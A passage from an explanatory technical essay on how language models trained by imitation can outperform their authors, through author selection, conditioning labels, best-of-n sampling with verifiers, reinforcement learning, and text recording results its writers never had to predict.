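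The gain depends on how much authors write in their own fields. If each author wrote a share w of their text in their own field, the model would be right with probability 0.3 + 0.6w. At w = 0.5 this is 60%, the same as either author. If the lawyer and the doctor each wrote a quarter of their text in their own field and the rest in the other's, the model would be right 45% of the time, less often than either author.

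### A condition for beating both authors

Abreu and colleagues call this mechanism skill selection. Their Theorem 2.1 states that if a perfect imitator of two authors, a and b, outperforms both on a test, then

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\Big[\big(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x)\big)\Big]>0$$

The first bracket is author a's advantage over author b in expected reward in context x, and the second is how much more likely a is than b to have written x. On average over the test, the author with the higher expected reward must also be the one more likely to have written the context.

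In context x, the model's reward exceeds author a's by $g(b\mid x)\,(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))$, so the model beats a only if this quantity is positive on average. Similarly, it beats b only if $g(a\mid x)\,(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))$ is positive on average. Adding the two conditions proves the theorem. For the lawyer and the doctor, each field contributes 0.6 × 0.8 to the sum, which therefore averages 0.48.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for the model to beat both authors. Suppose that instead of the two specialists, we have one author who is right 90% of the time in both fields and wrote 90% of the text in each, and another who is right 30% of the time and wrote the rest. The average is again 0.48 and the model is again right 84% of the time, but it is now worse than the better author. To guarantee that the model beats both, the two inequalities in the proof must hold separately.

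Abreu and colleagues tested skill selection on their invented knowledge graph, using simulated authors who specialise. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each author a separate accuracy for every cluster, so that an author knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts. A setting α controlled how far authors kept to what they knew. An author who was right about a cluster with probability s wrote down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). Authors never wrote about clusters they knew nothing about when α was 1, but wrote down a fifth of the facts they came across in those clusters when α was 0.8.

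With enough authors, the trained model completed nearly all the facts correctly at both levels of knowledge, and its accuracy rose as α went from 0.8 to 1. This is a large improvement on authors who each knew 1% of the facts. However, the researchers appear to have used greedy decoding, as they did in most of their earlier tests, so the result combines selection with a vote. If an author knows each cluster either completely or not at all, less than 5% of what that author writes is true at 1% knowledge and α = 0.8. Samples at temperature 1 would be right at the same rate, and any accuracy above that would come from the vote.

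Abreu and colleagues propose selection mainly for subjects on which non-specialists share a misconception. Their experiment does not test that case, because the simulated errors were independent. If one specialist who is always right and nine people with the same mistaken belief write equally often about a subject, greedy decoding gives the mistaken answer, but it is always right if the specialist writes more about the subject than the other nine together.

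### How much of the author a network can detect

The formula requires the model to infer from the text who is likely to be writing. Networks retain some of this information. Zhang and colleagues plotted their chess network's internal representations in two dimensions and report that these representations reflect the players' identities.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, measured this more directly in language models with 1.5 billion parameters. They fed a model up to the first 100 tokens of *Guardian* articles by 13 journalists and trained a small classifier to name the journalist from the model's internal state. When the classifier used the later layers, it named the right journalist for every article held out from its training. The researchers consider this an easy task, and journalists with regular beats differ in subject as well as style. The test also shows only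 that the internal state contains this information, not that the model uses it to predict what the journalist would write.

Higuchi and colleagues studied how much context a model needs, using artificial text whose sources they knew. They made 32 grammars to represent different authors by choosing one of two alternatives at each of five levels of rules. They trained one transformer on text without labels. For other models, they put labels naming some or all of the chosen rules before half of the training texts. They then gave every model the beginning of an unlabelled string and checked whether its completion was grammatical.

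| Tokens in the prompt | Trained without labels | Labels for three levels | Labels for all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

A five-token prompt was enough for the model without labels, but the models with three or five labels did very badly on prompts that short. A classifier that read these models' internal states identified the grammar about as well as chance. Higuchi and colleagues attribute this to training, where a model that often receives the source as a label gets less practice at inferring it. On longer prompts the difference mostly disappeared, and three labels gave a small advantage.

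All the models had almost the same average log loss on unlabelled text. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can identify a text's source from a short prompt, even though a perfect fit would require it to.

### Labels before the text

Instead of leaving the model to infer the author, developers can put a description of the text in front of it. Let ℓ be such a label. For a perfect imitator, Bayes' rule gives

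$$P(y\mid x,\ell)=P(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(\ell\mid x,y)}{P(\ell\mid x)}$$

Conditioning on a label makes an output more probable if that output carries the label more often than the average output does. In the example of the two specialists, the label "written by a lawyer" would raise accuracy on legal questions from 84% to 90%, and "written by a doctor" would lower it to 30%. A label that names the author can raise accuracy no higher than the best author's, but a label for whether the output itself is correct can raise it further. If every answer in the corpus were marked as correct or incorrect, a perfect imitator asked for a correct answer would always give one, just as if someone had sampled answers until one passed a check.

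An early application in reinforcement learning is Decision Transformer, a 2021 method that learns by imitation from records of an agent's behaviour. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes the network as predicting each action from the earlier situations and actions and from the total reward the agent went on to collect. To use the network, someone enters a high total and takes the predicted action. The reward acts as a label, so the network is still only predicting recorded actions. A chess record that opened with the players' ratings would work similarly.

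*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text. The researchers used a classifier to score every sentence of a 3.3-billion-token corpus for toxicity, and placed a special token meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence. They then trained a 124-million-parameter network on the labelled corpus by ordinary next-token prediction. When given the "good" token, the network produced samples with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a network trained on the same corpus without labels. Discarding the worst text also reduced toxicity, but in two of the three tasks the researchers studied, it reduced general ability more than any other method. Labelling keeps the bad text in the training data, so the model can learn from it and still avoid reproducing it when asked for good text.

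#### Web addresses and quality scores

Web pages are already labeled by their addresses. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and removed the names for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average score over ten tests of a standard model trained on 50% more text, even with no address in the prompt.

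They also put web addresses in front of test questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, with no worked examples in the prompt. 4chan is an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster is a trivia site.

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
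| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On all four tests, the differences are in the direction expected if the context selects among authors. With 1,000 questions per test, gaps of one or two points could be chance, but the 7.3-point gap between the two sites on CommonsenseQA is unlikely to be. Format may explain part of that gap, because a trivia site is full of short questions with short answers. When the prompt already contained five worked examples, adding addresses invented to suit each test raised the average over ten tests only from 56.7 to 57.2.

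Those addresses worked even though they were invented, presumably because the model had learned what kind of text tends to accompany words like "quiz" in a domain name. But the improvement from training with addresses didn't depend on what the names meant. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the model did equally well without an address in the prompt, so the strings only had to show which pages belonged together.

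Quality labels have a small measured effect, although they might seem more useful than web addresses. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a different kind of label for each model, and then tested them with and without a suitable label in the prompt. A model trained without labels averaged 46.7 over nine tests.

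| Label used in training | No label in the prompt | Suitable label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Quality score | 46.6 | 47.0 |

Asking for the highest quality score in the prompt gained 0.4 points over using no label, which left the model only 0.3 points above the one trained without labels. The gain may have been small partly because the corpus contained only pages that a classifier had already rated as educational, so the score could only separate good pages from slightly better ones. The researchers also failed to reproduce the advantage that Gao and colleagues found for removing addresses at the end of training, possibly because the two studies used different data and tests.

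In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that finer labels help more in training. A quality score rounded to three values gave no improvement. With a score at least ten times finer, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched a standard model trained on 100 billion. They tested these models without a label in the prompt, so the result shows how efficiently a model learns, not whether it can pick out better authors on request.

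#### Expert personas

People often begin a prompt by telling a chatbot that it is an experienced doctor or a leading mathematician. With a pure imitator, such a persona works like any other context, by shifting the weights towards authors whose text follows sentences like that one. The experiments with addresses suggest that a cue may do little unless it appears in the training text. When Gao and colleagues gave their invented addresses to a model with ordinary training, its average moved only from 55.7 to 55.8. Wikipedia's address did make the same model's samples less toxic, so a cue can change the tone of the text without much effect on its accuracy. Gao and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Weller and colleagues that phrases such as "according to Wikipedia" improved performance. That phrase is common in ordinary text, unlike a bare address at the top of a page.

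### Flawed prompts

The context can select careless authors as easily as careful ones. Suppose half of the text on a subject comes from careful authors, who are right 90% of the time, and half from careless ones, who are right 50% of the time. If the prompt gives no sign of which kind is writing, the model is right 70% of the time. Now suppose the prompt contains a mistake that 30% of the careless authors would make, but only 3% of the careful ones. The odds become 10 to 1 that a careless author is writing, and the model's accuracy on the next question falls to 54%.

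A mistake in the prompt can make a model less accurate without removing any of its knowledge, because a prompt without the mistake would restore its accuracy. Codex, for example, wrote more bugs when the code in its prompt was buggy.

### Labels that measure something else

A label selects for whatever makes people or programs attach it. Take the 70–30 split between Canberra and Sydney again. If 10% of the people who write Canberra call themselves experts and 30% of those who write Sydney do, the probability of Canberra in a text by a self-described expert is

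$$\frac{0.7\times 0.1}{0.7\times 0.1+0.3\times 0.3}\approx 0.44$$

Asking this model for an expert's answer would lower its accuracy from 70% to 44%. These proportions are made up, and real experts are usually more accurate than the average author. But a phrase like "I am an expert" is the writer's own claim, so it can reflect confidence or status as easily as knowledge.

For example, in another experiment, Korbak and colleagues labelled lines of Python code by whether they followed the language's official style guide. Asking for good style sharply reduced style violations, but the network trained with labels did worse on the HumanEval programming problems than the one trained without them. Networks this small solve few of the problems, so the drop is weak evidence that style labels do harm, but there is no sign that selecting tidy code also selected correct code. The quality scores for web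 pages have a similar weakness. They estimate how educational another language model would rate a page, so a well-organised page that clearly explains a false belief can score well.

Some methods amplify a label beyond its ordinary effect. For models trained with labels, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi sampled with probabilities proportional to

$$P(y\mid x)\left(\frac{P(y\mid x,\ell)}{P(y\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

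where γ = 0 ignores the label, γ = 1 is ordinary conditioning, and a larger γ exaggerates the difference the label makes. They mostly used γ = 1.5. This helps if the label goes with what the user wants and makes matters worse if it doesn't. With the misleading expert label, γ = 1.5 would reduce the probability of Canberra further, from 44% to 31%.

### Luck and skill

Conditioning on a good outcome can go wrong even when the label is accurate. Paster and colleagues show this with a gamble. An agent has three choices, and in the recorded data it picks each a third of the time. One choice always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The last never pays exactly 1.

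Suppose somebody trains a model on these records and asks it for a reward of 1. Two thirds of the episodes that ended with a reward of 1 came from the safe choice and one third from the gamble. A perfect imitator therefore gambles one time in three, and earns on average

$$\tfrac23\times 1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx -0.17$$

Always taking the safe choice would have earned 1. More data cannot help, because the model has learned the proportions correctly. The records of success include only the gamblers who won, and the model cannot reproduce their luck. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on this task, its best average reward was −0.02, close to what the calculation predicts.

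Large losses are what make the gamble so costly. If every choice could only win or lose, a model asked for a win would take each choice in proportion to how often the agent made it and won. Let $p_a$ be the probability of choice a in the data and $q_a$ its chance of winning. The model's chance of winning is then

$$\frac{\sum_a p_a q_a^2}{\sum_a p_a q_a}\ \ge\ \sum_a p_a q_a$$

where the right-hand side is the win rate of plain imitation. Asking for a win can't do harm here, but luck still limits the benefit. With equal numbers of sure wins and coin flips in the data, plain imitation wins 75% of the time and a model asked for a win 83%, although always choosing the sure win was possible.

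For some questions luck makes no difference. If a student guesses the answer to a sum correctly, it is still correct when a model repeats it. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing that outcome would not help predict how the world responds to the agent's actions. The correctness of a sum meets this condition because it depends only on what the author wrote. The success of an investment tip also depends on the market, so a model asked for advice from people who got rich will imitate some who were just lucky, such as lottery winners.

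Averaging removes much of the luck. Paster and colleagues propose grouping episodes by what the agent did, keeping information about chance events out of the grouping as far as possible, and labelling each episode with its group's average reward. In the gamble, every episode with the bad bet would be labelled −2.5, even those that won, and a request for 1 would produce only the safe choice. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the method reached the target tile in 81% of games, compared with 57% for Decision Transformer. The method needs a network that can predict the environment fairly well. A chess rating is a simpler label of the same kind. It summarises many games, whereas the result of one game may depend on a single blunder by the opponent.

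## Choosing the best of several outputs

A label for correct answers has to be in the training text, but answers can also be checked after the model writes them. Proposition 1 covers a program that draws one output and always uses it. In best-of-n, the program draws n outputs, a selector scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The ideal selector is a perfect verifier, which passes every correct output and rejects every wrong one. A proof checker comes close for formal proofs, and programmers use test suites to check code.

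### What a perfect verifier can do

If each output is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all n are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. At least one is correct with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, the chance of at least one correct output is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%. With 228 outputs it reaches 99%. The model is still wrong 49 times out of 50, but the user sees only the selected output.

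The gain depends on how p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, varies between questions. Suppose a model has p = 0.02 on every question of an algebra test, and p = 0.04 on half the questions of a geometry test and 0 on the rest. Its average accuracy is 2% on both tests. With 100 attempts per question and a perfect verifier, it would solve 87% of the algebra test but only 49% of the geometry test.

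People also do better when they can try again. A person who is right 60% of the time would be right 99% of the time with five independent attempts and a way to check each one. A fair comparison between a model and the people who wrote its training data must give both the same number of attempts and the same way to check them.

### How far selection moves the output

Selection changes the distribution of what the user sees, and the size of the change has a simple limit. Suppose no two outputs get the same score. Let u be an output's rank, meaning the probability that a fresh sample would score lower. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n are, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the selected outputs to the model's ordinary ones is then

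$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula is an upper bound, because ties between outputs can only reduce the divergence. The bound is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. With a pass-or-fail verifier and p = 0.02, the actual divergence for n = 100 is about 3.0 nats.

Best-of-100 moves 3.0 nats, which is a large distance for a single answer. A model whose log loss is within 0.005 nats of the best possible can be at most five percentage points more accurate than its data, and 3.0 nats is about 600 times as far. But over a solution of 600 tokens, it is only 0.005 nats per token. A very small average change at each token is enough to raise the success rate from 2% to 87%, if the changes are the right ones.

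### Where the added information comes from

Instead of fixing n, a program can keep drawing until an output passes. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. With a perfect verifier, the probability of ending up with output y is

$$P(y\mid x,\text{correct})=\begin{cases}P(y\mid x)/p&\text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Sampling until an output is correct draws from the model's distribution conditioned on success, which is the same distribution that reliable correctness labels in the training text would give. If each output is correct with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, or 50 when p = 0.02. Correct outputs keep their relative frequencies, so a correct proof that was twice as common as another before selection is still twice as common afterwards.

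All of the improvement comes from the verifier. If it scored outputs at random, the chosen one would be correct 2% of the time, however many the program drew. The model makes p large enough for the search to be practical. Typing random characters on a 50-key keyboard would produce a particular 40-character answer about once in 10<sup>68</sup> attempts. The verifier also has to judge the output itself, because a verifier that judged by real-world results would keep lucky outputs as well as good ones.

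### Imperfect selectors

Most verifiers make mistakes, and when correct outputs are rare, even a few mistakes matter. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program but also 5% of the wrong ones. With p = 0.02, the share of passing programs that are correct is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\times 0.05}\approx 29\%$$

Drawing more programs makes it more likely that at least one will pass the tests, but it cannot raise the accuracy of the chosen program above 29%. If the tests passed only one wrong program in 1,000, the limit would be 95%.

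When no test exists, developers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an output is. Its scores are imperfect, so picking the top-scoring output from a larger batch can give a worse result, which researchers call over-optimisation. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are correct and score 0.9, another 0.5% are wrong but look impressive and score 1.0, and the rest score lower. The chosen output is correct only if the batch contains a correct output and no impressive wrong one. That happens 2% of the time with one output, 17% with 10 and 53% with 100, but only 0.7% with 1,000.

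A model's own probability for a text is also an imperfect score. Talwar and colleagues sampled low-temperature answers from the Qwen2.5-7B base model and chose among them by total log-probability, which favours short answers. Accuracy on MATH500 was 62.6%, compared with 63.1% without selection. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling, which searches for likely texts, on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and it did not consistently improve accuracy.

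Majority voting needs neither a verifier nor a scorer. The program draws many solutions and returns the most common final answer. As the number of solutions grows, the result converges on the model's most probable answer. If that answer is wrong, voting makes the error more frequent, as greedy decoding does. For example, if 45% of solutions are right and 55% reach the same wrong answer, a vote among 101 solutions returns the right answer only about 16% of the time. A correct answer that appears in 2% of the solutions almost never wins a vote, although a verifier would find it easily.

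### Experiments with repeated sampling

The standard measure in these experiments is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of n outputs is correct. Researchers also write it as pass@n or pass@k. To estimate it, they draw a larger number N of outputs for each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random n of the N would include at least one of them:

$$1-\binom{N-c}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

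If 3 of 100 solutions are correct, for example, the coverage estimate for ten attempts is 27%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) drew up to 10,000 outputs per problem in mathematics and programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, 250 attempts with a 15.9% chance of success each would have solved practically all of them, so the problems must differ greatly in difficulty.

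Some of the models were trained only by imitation. One of them, Pythia-160M, a very small base model, solved 0.27% of a sample of competition problems from the MATH collection with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many of these correct answers may be guesses, because the researchers checked only the final answer, and 10,000 guesses will often include the right whole number. They also graded 105 solutions in which a stronger, instruction-tuned model had reached the correct final answer to simpler problems, and found valid reasoning in 96, but this doesn't show that Pythia's reasoning was valid. On competitive programming, where guessing hardly helps, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

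Coverage often rose smoothly with the number of attempts n. Brown and colleagues fitted it with the formula

$$\text{coverage}\approx\exp(an^b)$$

where a and b are constants for each model and task. The fit was poor for some models, particularly on formal proofs.

Without a verifier, most of the benefit of sampling more outputs disappeared. On the MATH problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the share of problems it solved at least once) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, by a reward model, and by a vote weighted with the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so they still failed to pick a correct solution for more than half the problems.

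The tests for code were also unreliable. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same solution could pass on one run and fail on another. Results were similar without those problems. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Repeated sampling looks worse than it is when tests wrongly reject a solution, and better when a solution passes by luck.

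More recent experiments show the same gap between writing a correct answer and choosing it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues drew 16 solutions for each of 120 AIME problems from Qwen3-4B-Base at a temperature of 0.6. A single solution was right 10.0% of the time. Averaged over the four competition years, a majority vote was right 16.7% of the time, and 30.0% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 16. Voting gave about a third of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have given.

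### Training on what passes

Developers can make the effect of a verifier permanent by training the model on the outputs that passed. Suppose they ask a perfect imitator for the capital of Australia 1,000 times, check the answers against an atlas, and keep the 700 or so that name Canberra. If they train it on those answers with ordinary log loss, the best fit is a model that always answers Canberra. Proposition 1 still holds, but it now applies to the selected answers, which are all correct.

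The new model no longer imitates the original text, and its log loss on that text is higher. Selection also changes how much the model trains on each problem. If the developers keep every correct solution, a problem the model solves in 50% of attempts supplies 50 times as many training examples as one it solves in 1%.

Reinforcement learning (RL) repeats the cycle of sampling, scoring and training. In GRPO, the program draws a group of solutions to the same problem, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes its advantage

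$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

It then adjusts the network's weights to make solutions with a positive advantage more probable and solutions with a negative advantage less probable. If one solution in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the advantage of each wrong solution is −0.38.

The target of this training also has a formula if developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model p. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence from the new model π to p. As Talwar and colleagues explain, the distribution with the highest average reward after the penalty is

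$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. A model that starts with a 2% success rate would reach 75% with β = 0.2 and 99.8% with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the distribution that rejection sampling produces. Any output with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability in the target.

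Many developers leave the penalty out. Training still starts from the imitator, but the reward does not encourage the model to keep the imitator's variety, since a model that writes the same correct solution every time gets the maximum reward.

The model also learns only what the reward measures, and a reward for the final answer does not check the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such rewards do not ensure that a model's written reasoning supports its answer or that the answer depends on that reasoning. Adding a reward for these properties improved them without reducing accuracy.

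### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

RL could teach a model to solve problems that were out of its reach, or it could only increase how often the model writes solutions that the base model already produces occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of problems that models solved at least once in a given number of attempts, before and after RL. With one attempt, the RL models did much better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them.

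In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps of RL | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
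| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy with one attempt rose while coverage with 256 attempts slowly fell. Another RL version of this model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 with up to 1,024 attempts, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. To see whether the base model could have written the RL model's solutions, Yue and colleagues measured how probable those solutions were under the base model. They checked only two problems, and on these the solutions resembled the base model's own more probable outputs.

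Lucky guesses explain some of the base models' successes, but probably not most. When Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME problems that the base model seldom got right, they found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. Base models also caught up on code, where passing all the tests by guesswork is nearly impossible.

They conclude that the reasoning abilities of current RL models come from the base model and are bounded by it. Their results better support the weaker claim that RL usually adds little coverage at these numbers of attempts. On MATH500, models trained with each of the six RL algorithms they compared had slightly higher coverage than the base model at 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved one that the base model never solved.

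#### What counts as an ability

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to have an ability. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 23% with 256 attempts and 64% with 1,024. In either case, a user without a verifier could not tell which attempt was correct. If RL makes the same model solve the problem half the time, the model is much more useful in practice, even though its coverage with unlimited attempts has not changed.

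Making rare successes common can also make longer tasks possible. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps, and a base model gets each right 10% of the time. It completes the whole task once in ten billion attempts. If RL on the separate steps raises each to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no realistic number of samples from it would have included a complete solution.

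#### Problems that never give a reward

RL has difficulty with problems the model never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that if every solution in a group is wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each solution has a 0.02 probability of being correct, 15% of groups of eight contain a correct one, but if the probability is 0.0001, fewer than one group in 1,000 does. AlphaGo Zero did not have this difficulty, because every game it played against itself had a winner.

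To get past this limit, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained the model briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. After three rounds, average coverage with 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than before training, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

This shows that a model can exceed its earlier limit, but not that the reward was responsible, because the new solutions came from the teacher and the model learned them by imitation. Yue and colleagues found something similar for distillation, in which a model is trained by next-token prediction on a stronger model's solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. In these experiments, imitating a better author expanded coverage more reliably than rewarding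 the model for its own successes.

Some evidence also favors RL itself. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL expanded what a model could solve, and other work in which RL looked better when the measure considered the reasoning as well as the answer. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result. When they drew 32 solutions per problem in training instead of 8, coverage improved slightly, but the base model still did better.

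#### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the decisions that RL changes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then built a hybrid of the base model and the RL model. When both models have the same most probable next token, the hybrid samples from the base model. When they differ, which happened at about 4% of positions, it takes the RL model's token. In the main run, the hybrid recovered 90.5% of RL's accuracy gain. In a larger run, the three systems solved the following percentages of the AIME problems.

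| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base and RL models perform equally well at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The hybrid solves more problems than the RL model, so the RL model's choices can be useful in ways that aren't reflected in its own coverage. This isn't proof of new abilities, because the hybrid's 5.9-point lead over the base model has a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 10.7, and the researchers acknowledge that a limited number of samples cannot reveal everything a model can write. The hybrid also must run both models at every token.

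Part of the improvement came from the first word. The RL model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. Here the context selected better text, although forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The later changes were harder to copy. In the solutions the researchers examined, about three quarters of these changes were ordinary differences in wording. The RL model also wrote "Wait" much more often than the base model, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule reduced the base model's accuracy to 4.5%.

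These results also show that RL can do more than sharpening, even if every solution it reinforces came from the base model. On MATH500, Karan and Du had found that power sampling, which uses no verifier, came close to RL. With three other pairs of models, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that it recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's improvement. Part of this difference arises because they measured improvement over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already sharpened. But on the AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. Sharpening favours outputs that are already likely under the model, whereas a reward can favour a correct solution that is rare.

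### What the leading systems can show about imitation

The dispute is about how much RL adds to a model's coverage, not whether it greatly improves accuracy with one attempt, which most benchmark scores measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL for reasoning as central to systems such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. When such a system solves a problem that its authors could not, imitation, the rewards in training, and any selection among several attempts before the user sees an answer may each have contributed.

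A model trained only to predict text can also benefit from rewards indirectly. The distilled model, for example, learned to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which RL had already improved. A base model can benefit in the same way if its corpus includes text from RL-trained systems.

The achievements of current leading systems therefore don't show how far imitation of people can go. The failures of base models don't show this either, because Qwen3-4B-Base solves only a tenth of the AIME problems on a single attempt but solves more than three fifths of them at least once in 256 attempts.

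## Text that records what its authors could not have worked out

A model that perfectly imitates its training text is as accurate as the people who wrote it, but those people may have looked up the answer, measured it or worked backward from it. A person who has to predict the answer from only the preceding words, as the model does, may do much worse than the writers did, and therefore much worse than the model.

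### Primes and their product

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave an extreme example in 2023. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Such a list is easy to write, because the writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". But a reader who has seen only 8633 has to factor it to know what comes next.

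Factoring a small product is merely tedious. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a method for recovering them from the product in a realistic time on existing computers. If the writer had put the primes first, predicting the rest of the line would take only multiplication.

This is consistent with the ceiling argument, because every line of the list is correct and a perfect imitator's samples would be exactly as accurate. But the imitator would be far better at factoring than any person, including whoever wrote the list, who never had to factor anything.

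Progress towards factoring lowers the training loss. Suppose the primes have five digits and the smaller one comes first. There are 8,363 five-digit primes, so a model that treats them all as equally likely has a log loss of ln 8363, or about 9.0 nats, on the first prime of each line. A model that can factor has a loss of zero. Yudkowsky's point was that the reward for better prediction continues past the level of the smartest person who wrote any of the text, because predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it.

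Edited prose is a milder case. A poet may spend an hour on a verse and change its first line to fit a rhyme found later. A mathematician may search for a week before writing down a counterexample in one line. The published text contains none of this work, but the model has to predict each word of it from the words before. If the model's samples were as good as the text, it would produce on the first attempt what took the author many drafts.

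### Facts the context leaves open

The product of two primes determines the primes, so a predictor with enough computing power could always find them. Most facts are not like this. Take again the reporter who has read the rain gauge, and suppose it rains on 30% of days. If nothing earlier in the report gives a clue, the best a model can do is give rain a probability of 30%. Its samples then agree with the gauge with probability

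$$0.3^2+0.7^2=0.58$$

The reporter is right every time, and a person who always guessed that it stayed dry would be right 70% of the time. The equality in Proposition 1 fails here because it assumes that whether an answer is right depends only on the context and the output, and in this case it also depends on the weather. The model can't report the measurement because it has no access to it, and more computing power would not help. Its probabilities are still calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time.

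Scientific results lie between the two cases. A description of an experiment doesn't determine the outcome, but someone who knows the field can often narrow it down. The researchers didn't have to predict it, because they could run the experiment and record what happened. A model that predicts their results section well is forecasting that outcome.

### People and models guessing the next token

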